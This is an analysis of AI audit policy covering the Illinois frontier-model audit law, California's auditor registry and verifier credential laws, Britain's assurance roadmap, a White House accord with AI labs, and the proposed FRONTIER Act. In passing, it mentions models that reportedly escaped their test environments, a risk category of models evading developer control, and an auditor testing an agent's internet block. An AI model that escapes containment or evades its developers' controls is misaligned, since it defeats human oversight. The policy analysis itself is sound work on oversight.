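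Any company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. It needs an audit only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with the world's most capable model and $400 million in revenue would not need one. The threshold exempts the companies least able to afford an audit, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

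The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
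- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition would cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent that injured 60 people, but probably not an AI agent that injured 60 patients by accidentally wiping a hospital's records, because accidental deletion is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes. The definition also excludes bias and everyday reliability. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, another bill from the same session, combined audits of large frontier developers with child-protection rules that also covered chatbot providers.

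The classification does not depend on what data a system can access. The model behind the file-editing agent stays in the same class whether the agent can open one folder or the entire payroll. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. He wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces his veto message.

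A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same gap. It imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047, so it does less harm when it covers a powerful model that people use only for harmless tasks. But it still doesn't cover a small model with dangerous permissions, and neither does the Illinois law.

### The yearly audit

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a report with each new model, and whether it has followed its own framework.

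The audit covers only the section of the law that contains these duties. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company met it. The auditor would still check whether the company followed its own incident response plan.

The duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

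The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm that brings in specialists could qualify. Unlike Gujarat's old system, the law doesn't require auditors to be certified or developers to change auditor after a set number of years. A developer that dislikes its report can hire a different auditor the following year.

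Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for accounting but not yet for auditing frontier AI. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one released in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. It mainly guides organisations in managing their own risks, so an auditor would still have to work out how to test a developer's claims.

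The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company can make her read them on its premises, limit her notes and copies, and require confidentiality. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that she needs both, but the wording most naturally suggests grey-box access, with broad access to documents and limited access to the model itself.

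The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report describes the auditor's methods and evidence, names everyone who worked on the audit, and discloses their conflicts of interest.

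### What follows from a bad report

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. Unlike the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the law provides no arbitrator for disputes.

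State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version as well. Another clause exempts any unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, though the law doesn't specify how.

A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a bad audit report could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit seeking fines. Only the attorney general can bring such a suit. A bad report isn't a violation in itself, and it doesn't give the state the power to stop a model's release.

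The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, or 3%. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit might be no more than the cost of a thorough one. A developer would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

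The law also protects safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general, which could help if a company hides documents from its auditor. It does not fine careless auditors, but the version of SB 53 that the California committee approved in July 2025 would have penalised them.

### Auditing compliance and auditing safety

One developer might promise to have outside experts spend 200 hours trying to get help with weapons from each new model, then keep that promise for four models but allow only 120 hours for the fifth. Another might promise to "test as appropriate" and have one employee spend an afternoon on each model. The auditor would probably have to report a deviation at the first company but might find none at the second, even though the first tests far more carefully.

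This can happen because the Illinois audit checks whether a company has followed the rules, not whether its models could cause serious harm. The recommendations required by the law are about improving compliance, so an auditor who thought 200 hours was too few wouldn't have to mention it. The law could also encourage vague frameworks, since precise promises are easier to break. A developer is free to weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

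Supporters of this approach accept that companies write their own rules. "They will be making those public, and then they will have to follow them," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee, in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Without an audit, outsiders often can't tell whether a company has followed its rules. Under the Illinois law, an auditor with unredacted documents would check this, and a breach could lead to a fine.

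Leaving the details to companies also keeps immature science out of the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to build, and that experts disagree about the key risks. If legislators had written a particular biology test into the law in 2026, they might soon have had to replace it.

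These are good reasons not to prescribe tests, but they don't justify accepting a framework that is too vague to check. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, auditors would also have judged whether a company's safety plan was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its practices. A plan to "test as appropriate" would probably have failed that check. The Illinois law has no such requirement, but the state could add one without taking a position on which tests are best.

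### How California and New York lost their audits

SB 1047 would have required third-party audits and created a state board to set standards for them. After vetoing it, Newsom commissioned a report from experts, who concluded in June 2025 that third-party risk assessment was essential. The following month, the California committee added yearly audits to SB 53, arguing that developers shouldn't assess themselves, just as students shouldn't grade their own exams. The audits wouldn't have started until 2030, because commenters had warned that the field lacked standards and that evaluators struggled to get access to models.

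By September the bill no longer required audits. The committee's analysis for its hearing that month, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists them first among the provisions cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. Legislators probably cut the audits more to get the bill passed than out of concern about a shortage of auditors, because the 2030 start date had already addressed much of that concern.

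New York dropped its audit requirement earlier. As Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it, the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and report to the attorney general every year. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an amendment removed this requirement before the final negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The article attributes the removal of the bill's whistleblower protections to Bores's view that existing labour law mostly covered them, but gives no reason for removing the audits. The Californian committee's July analysis still treated the audits as part of RAISE because it relied on an early version of the bill.

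Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with California's weaker wording, as City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports. The compromise kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but dropped a ban on releasing models that their developer had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would add yearly third-party checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

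### OpenAI's support and federal opposition

Illinois therefore required the kind of audit that California had dropped, and set it to start two years sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. A year earlier, OpenAI had complained about regulation "stifling innovation", as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* recounts. OpenAI may have supported the Illinois law partly because, apart from the audit, it adds little to what California already requires, and the audit mainly checks whether OpenAI follows rules it writes itself.

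The Trump administration opposes such state laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that when Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling to.

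The law lets a developer follow a federal standard instead if Illinois officials have designated it as equivalent. They can do so only if the standard also requires independent audits. Congress could still override the Illinois law altogether.

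## California: registering and licensing the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI. According to Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may audit AI. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor, and legislators had cut yearly audits from SB 53 a year earlier. Illinois, by contrast, made audits compulsory before anyone had agreed on standards for the auditors.

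AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state if they check companies' compliance with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with expertise in the risks of AI, who become independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes. Newsom brought their deadlines forward by executive order on 18 September, and two months later his administration proposed making outside checks compulsory. By early December, the legislature hadn't yet acted on those proposals:

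| Measure | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for IVOs (SB 813) | Law | Due by 1 May 2027, under the executive order |
| Registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Law | Due by 1 December 2027, under the executive order |
| Ban on compliance audits by unregistered auditors (AB 1405) | Law | 1 January 2029 |
| State safety standards, with compulsory checks by licensed IVOs | Proposed | None |
| Emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that builds AI | Proposed | None |
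| Auditors assigned by the state | Suggested for consideration | None |

Neither law sorts AI systems into classes. The same rules apply whether an auditor is examining a hiring tool or a frontier model, regardless of the system's training compute or the data it can access.

### Who has to register

From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who checks whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 would have to register. METR probably wouldn't need to register just to test whether a model can automate research, because that test measures the model's abilities rather than the company's compliance.

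Legislators considered broader definitions. One draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) covered audits of whether a system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Another, analysed by the California State Assembly, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final wording spares researchers some paperwork, but it doesn't make clear whether every auditor is covered. An auditor who reviews the procedures behind the hiring tool clearly has to register, but one who only measures how the tool ranks women could argue that she isn't examining internal controls.

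To register, an auditor pays a fee and discloses the California laws it audits under, its certifications, and its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It can redact trade secrets from the procedure. The law requires no exam or minimum qualifications, but the auditor must assign each audit a team with the necessary skills.

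Auditors must print their registration number on all advertising. The registry will carry a prominent notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed, but a customer who sees only the advertisement could easily mistake the number for an endorsement.

### The independence rules

A registered auditor may not:

- take an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
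- audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company
- assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit
- let the people doing the audit seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they take part in it

Suppose an engineer builds the hiring tool's ranking model and leaves the company in March 2029. Her new employer, an audit firm, can't assign her to an audit of the tool that autumn, but it can from April 2030. Until then, the firm can audit the tool with other staff. A former payroll clerk from her old company could join the audit team immediately because he never worked on the tool.

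The rule on auditors going to work for companies they have audited is weaker. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law's bar applies only during the audit, so an auditor can apply to the company soon after signing her report. This would stop Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator from negotiating over a job offer halfway through the audit, but it doesn't stop an auditor from going easy on a company she hopes to join. With a longer bar, though, some experts would refuse audit work because it closed off their best-paid jobs for a year.

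Under the law, reasonable pay for an audit also isn't a conflict of interest in itself, so the company can choose and pay its auditor. Nothing limits how much of its income an auditor may get from one client or how many years in a row it may audit the same company.

The rules are different for licensed accountants. An accounting firm counts as meeting the requirements on independence and report contents if it follows its profession's code and standards and its report covers the required subjects. If the Government Operations Agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. Relying on the profession's rules is reasonable for independence, since accountants have had detailed rules on it for decades and a board that can discipline them. Their standards are less useful for judging whether an AI model was tested well, so an accounting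 firm would still need specialists.

### Reports that only the company has to see

An audit report must include its scope and objectives, the results and supporting evidence, and, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. It must also state whether the company has followed its own internal safety standards, to the extent that the audit covers them.

The most useful requirement is that the auditor describe anything within the scope that she didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available to her. Neither law gives her a right of access, so a company can still refuse to show her its training data or let her interview staff, but her report must disclose any material gap this leaves.

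The auditor gives this report to the company. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, whereas New York City and Illinois both require some form of publication. A company that commissions an audit voluntarily can keep a result it dislikes private, unless another law requires disclosure.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. These records would make re-checks like those in Gujarat possible, but the law doesn't provide for any. The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, an approach that also led New York City to rely on complaints. Few outsiders will know enough to complain, because they won't have seen the audit reports. The best-informed complaints will probably come from auditors' own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

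If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

### Becoming an IVO

SB 813 asks more of an auditor than AB 1405 does. An applicant has to show that it is competent and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The Government Operations Agency decides whom to designate. In setting its criteria, it must at least consider whether the applicant:

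- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them
- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- is free of the assessed company's control when it reaches its conclusions

An IVO can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but, as in Illinois, the fee can't depend on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold a developer's most valuable secrets and might be easier to break into than the developer.

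The criteria don't exist yet. To write them, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what an auditor would need to look at, but their employers would benefit from undemanding criteria. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. Fathom wants more auditing and is one of AVERI's funders.

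Each year, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The final version dropped a requirement in earlier versions to report on whether existing evaluations and safeguards were adequate for the risks the IVO observed, so legislators will learn mainly about the auditor rather than about AI.

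### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 states that nobody needs an audit to develop, sell or use AI in California. A company might still want one because the law affects what happens when someone sues, though legislators weakened that effect twice.

Suppose an AI agent wipes a customer's records and the customer sues the developer. Under an early version of the bill, state-approved private bodies would have certified models, and a developer could have used a certificate as an affirmative defence to escape liability. A later version created a rebuttable presumption that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. The customer could still have won, but only with evidence strong enough to overcome that presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so the court can weigh it with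 the other evidence.

Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against the developer. If the report listed a missing safeguard and the developer did nothing, the customer's lawyer could use the dated report as evidence that the developer knew.

Weakening the legal shield was probably right. If a certificate could defeat a lawsuit, developers would have had a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by a badly checked model would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistake. But the weaker shield also gives companies less reason to hire an IVO, especially if they expect bad results. Pressure may come from investors instead, since Mondaq advises them to ask whether a company has been audited, what the results were and whether the company fixed the problems.

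### Faster deadlines, and a much stronger proposal

Executive Order N-9-26 brought forward the agency's deadlines without adding any duties for companies. The agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and complete the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. AB 1405 had allowed until January 2029 for the registry. The order didn't change the date set by law for compulsory registration, so auditors should have about a year when registration is open but optional.

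The order also commissioned advice on stronger measures. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the ideas under consideration, including stationing an IVO inside every frontier lab and having an IVO verify the safety documents that developers already file. The agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, and Newsom released it on 18 November.

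Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would instead set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. State standards would close the main gap in the Illinois audit, which checks developers against their own rules.

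The voluntary credential would become a licence. The state could revoke it if an auditor lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assigning auditors would remove much of this pressure, though the Gujarat trial combined assignment with re-checks.

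One of the report's weaker funding ideas is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This would discourage careful audits, because the companies that paid for the most scrutiny would be charged the most. At a rate of 10%, a company would pay an extra $100,000 on a $1 million audit and $300,000 on a more thorough $3 million audit. A levy based on revenue or training compute would raise the same money without this effect.

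A bad audit result would have much more serious consequences than it does now. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could require that proof before they develop their models further. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. The state could also cap the share of computing power that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research.

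The plan covers only catastrophic risk, so an audit under it wouldn't check whether an AI system had discriminated against a rejected job applicant. People who helped write the recommendations argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. That could happen, but the biologists and security engineers on an IVO's staff wouldn't necessarily know how to measure discrimination.

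None of this binds anyone unless the legislature passes it. Legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin, who supports the plan, notes that Becerra also welcomed the standards and independent verification but didn't mention the cap on AI research. A law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If they passed it by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

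The shortage of auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the votes. Wiblin concedes that there aren't enough qualified evaluators to examine every lab in depth. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. One of its co-authors, Tino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic and welcomed the November report on the company's behalf.

### Regulatory markets

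One of the four advisers was Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who had helped develop the theory behind licensed private verifiers. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call the arrangement a regulatory market. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't keep up with it, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Their solution has four steps:

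1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve it.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks whether each regulator is achieving the outcome, and takes away the licences of those that aren't.

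The private regulators compete on method. One might inspect a car maker's code, while another might install sensors that report every near miss. If the second method prevents as many accidents at half the cost, car makers will switch to it, and legislators don't need to understand the sensors. SB 813 adopts part of this approach by letting each applicant propose its own methods, but it doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO.

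Regulators may instead compete on leniency, since a company that can choose its regulator has a strong incentive to pick the one that finds the fewest problems, as factories could in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark's fourth step is meant to prevent this. A lenient regulator may gain a client, but it risks losing its licence and with it all its clients.

The threat of revocation deters an IVO more when it has more to lose. Suppose an IVO has ten equally profitable clients and could win an eleventh by being lenient. Its profits would rise from 10 units to 11 if it kept its licence, and fall to zero if it were caught. On average, leniency is more profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. For a new IVO with one client and the prospect of a second, that threshold is 50%. The threat is therefore weakest for new firms, and nearly all IVOs will be new in 2027.

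The threat of revoking a licence can also fail with very large firms, because the government may not dare to carry it out. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of global accounting firms big enough to audit the largest companies fell from five to four. If California had three competent IVOs, revoking one licence would leave some developers without an auditor. Suspensions, fines and limits on taking new clients would be easier to impose.

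Revocation also requires the state to notice the leniency. The state can count car accidents, but catastrophes from frontier models should be too rare to show which verifiers are lenient. Suppose a careful verifier keeps a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a lenient one lets it rise to 1 in 100. The lenient verifier would still have about a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. The state would instead have to read the verifiers' evidence and repeat some of their tests, which would take much of the expertise that governments lack, according to the theory. A regulatory market seems better suited to the hiring tool, where a regulator could compare outcomes by group every year.

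If California assigned auditors, it would largely solve the problem of leniency, because auditors would no longer win business by pleasing developers. But it would also remove the customer choice that is supposed to reward better methods. The state could keep some competition by giving more assignments to IVOs whose findings hold up when checked. Congress is considering its own version of licensed verifiers.

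### Britain's choice: certify the people first

The United Kingdom has been more cautious. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, a broader term that includes auditing. It weighed three ways to show customers which providers are any good:

- **Professional certification** covers individuals, in the way that a chartered accountant holds a personal qualification.
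- **Process certification** covers a method, such as a particular procedure for testing a hiring tool for bias.
- **Accreditation** covers the organisation, such as a testing laboratory or an audit firm.

The department favoured starting with professional certification, because it is easier to say what an auditor should know and how she should behave than to set technical standards for AI assurance. The other two options involve checking a method or an organisation against such standards, and few are settled. Certifying a bias test too early could also lock in a bad one.

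Even so, the department planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics, written by a group of experts and industry bodies, rather than launch a certificate straight away. The code would be followed by a framework of the skills auditors need and guidance on the information they should be able to see. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, which it planned to open in spring 2026.

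California's IVO designation is closer to accreditation, and it faces the same problem that deterred the British, a lack of established standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few exist for frontier models. SB 813 partly allows for this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly, and applicants can fill some of the gaps with their own methods. But the agency will then have to judge methods that nobody has yet shown to work.

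Certifying people has another advantage, because AI companies keep hiring the best evaluators. If an IVO's three leading biologists leave for a developer, the IVO keeps its designation until the agency notices, while a personal certificate goes with its holder. The British plan is weaker on enforcement because a careless auditor can keep working despite a voluntary code of ethics. From 2029, California will be able to bar such an auditor from compliance audits by removing it from the registry.

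## The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Six large American AI companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. The promise is part of a voluntary accord that their executives signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September. The accord is already in effect but specifies little about what the auditors will do. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would specify much more. It would make outside checks compulsory for large AI developers and have the federal government license the organisations that check the very largest. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and one of its two main sponsors is rewriting it.

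### Four layers of checks

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It followed a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

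1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
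4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

While the developer is still testing the file-editing agent, the first layer might be a block on the agent's internet access and an alarm that goes off when the agent tries to get around it. The internal team would check that the block was on during each test. The outside auditor might try to get past the block, and the board committee would ask why a fault found in March was still there in June.

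Large public companies already organise their accounts this way, with bookkeeping controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But the accord has no equivalent of the detailed standards that financial auditors apply, or of the PCAOB, which inspects their work in the United States.

### What internal auditors can and can't add

Internal auditors are employees who check a company's controls but don't operate them. They can work all year, and the company has much less reason to hide trade secrets from them than from outside auditors. Suppose the internet block had failed in 2% of the agent's test runs. An outside auditor who examined 50 random runs would have a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. An internal team that examined 200 would have a 98% chance, and it could probably write a program to check every run.

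An internal team can also tell directors things that executives would prefer to leave out, but this depends on whom the team reports to. If it reports to the executive who wants to release a model, that executive can suppress its findings or cut its budget. This is harder when the team reports directly to the board committee, and the accord does give the committee reports from the internal auditors.

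The accord also makes the internal team responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. A team that designs a fix and then checks it is reviewing its own work. It would be safer for engineers to make the repair and for the team only to confirm that it worked.

Internal auditors can't do much to reassure the public, because their employer pays them and decides what to publish. They may also share their colleagues' assumptions about which dangers matter. Even a committee of directors that is independent of management may still want the company to release its product before a competitor does. Internal audit is therefore most useful to outsiders when an external auditor can read its reports and repeat some of its checks.

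### Deadlines but no criteria

The accord originally gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Reuters quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

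The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check the companies against. An auditor who starts early could warn a company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But if she helps write the standard, she will later audit some of her own work, which California's new law would forbid a registered auditor from doing.

Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The accord also does not specify what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the report, or what happens after a bad one. Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its commitment by hiring an evaluator on 31 December, giving her a week of API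 access in the spring, and keeping her report private.

The auditor's task is also narrow. A control can operate as intended and still be too weak, and an auditor who stuck to the accord's wording could pass it.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The best argument for this approach is speed. The accord gives companies three months from the signing to hire auditors, while the audit duty in Illinois starts in 2028. Companies may also find it easier to accept an auditor when their main rivals do too. But Amazon and Microsoft aren't among the signatories, and a company would face no penalty for quietly giving its auditor less access than the others give theirs. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

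### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt so far to write such a federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
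|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Has started or finished training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI in the past 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
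| **Very large** | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

A start-up with $400 million in yearly revenue does not need the Illinois audit, but it would need one under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, argues in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying the rules to spending spares smaller innovators.

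But a developer has to meet both financial tests. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and need no audit, even if it used a very capable model internally. Spending alone would be a better test, since low revenue doesn't make a model safer.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would have to consider gains in efficiency when doing so, though such gains are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the scheme. The under secretary could exempt more models as computing got cheaper but couldn't add a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

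As in Illinois, the bill covers catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. It doesn't cover bias, and its tiers don't depend on what data a system can reach. However, adding a feature that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk would require a new public report. This requirement might apply if a developer gave its agent tools to control a power grid, but probably not if it only let the agent delete an employer's files.

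### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The yearly auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The bill explicitly gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill's passage, so a promise to "test as appropriate" might no longer be enough.

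The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

For example, suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and might cause a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate such chances well enough to tell reliably whether a model should pass. Two competent IVOs could produce estimates that differ by a factor of 20 without either having made an obvious mistake.

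The standard also compares total benefits with total risk, so a very useful model can pass even if it lacks cheap safeguards. In the first case, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $2.5 billion in expected losses, but the developer could leave it out and still pass. The bill could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that is clearly worth its cost.

Even so, this is a better question than whether a company kept its promises, because an IVO could report that a developer followed its framework perfectly but that the framework was bad.

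### Getting and losing a licence

To become an IVO, an organisation would submit a plan to the under secretary covering:

- the tests and methods it would use
- how it would recommend fixes and check that developers made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- its subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff

The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. That independence would be hard to keep because each developer would hire its own IVO, and few companies would be large enough to need one, so an IVO might depend on two or three clients. The under secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, but the bill neither requires developers to change IVOs periodically nor has the government assign them.

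An IVO would lose its licence if it misled the under secretary, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The exception is if the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing.

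The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, so the government could discover a lenient IVO before a catastrophe. This resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, but the colleges there re-checked a random fifth of the readings, while the under secretary would choose when to order an assessment. Random selection would be better, because an official who has to pick a target may avoid the most powerful companies.

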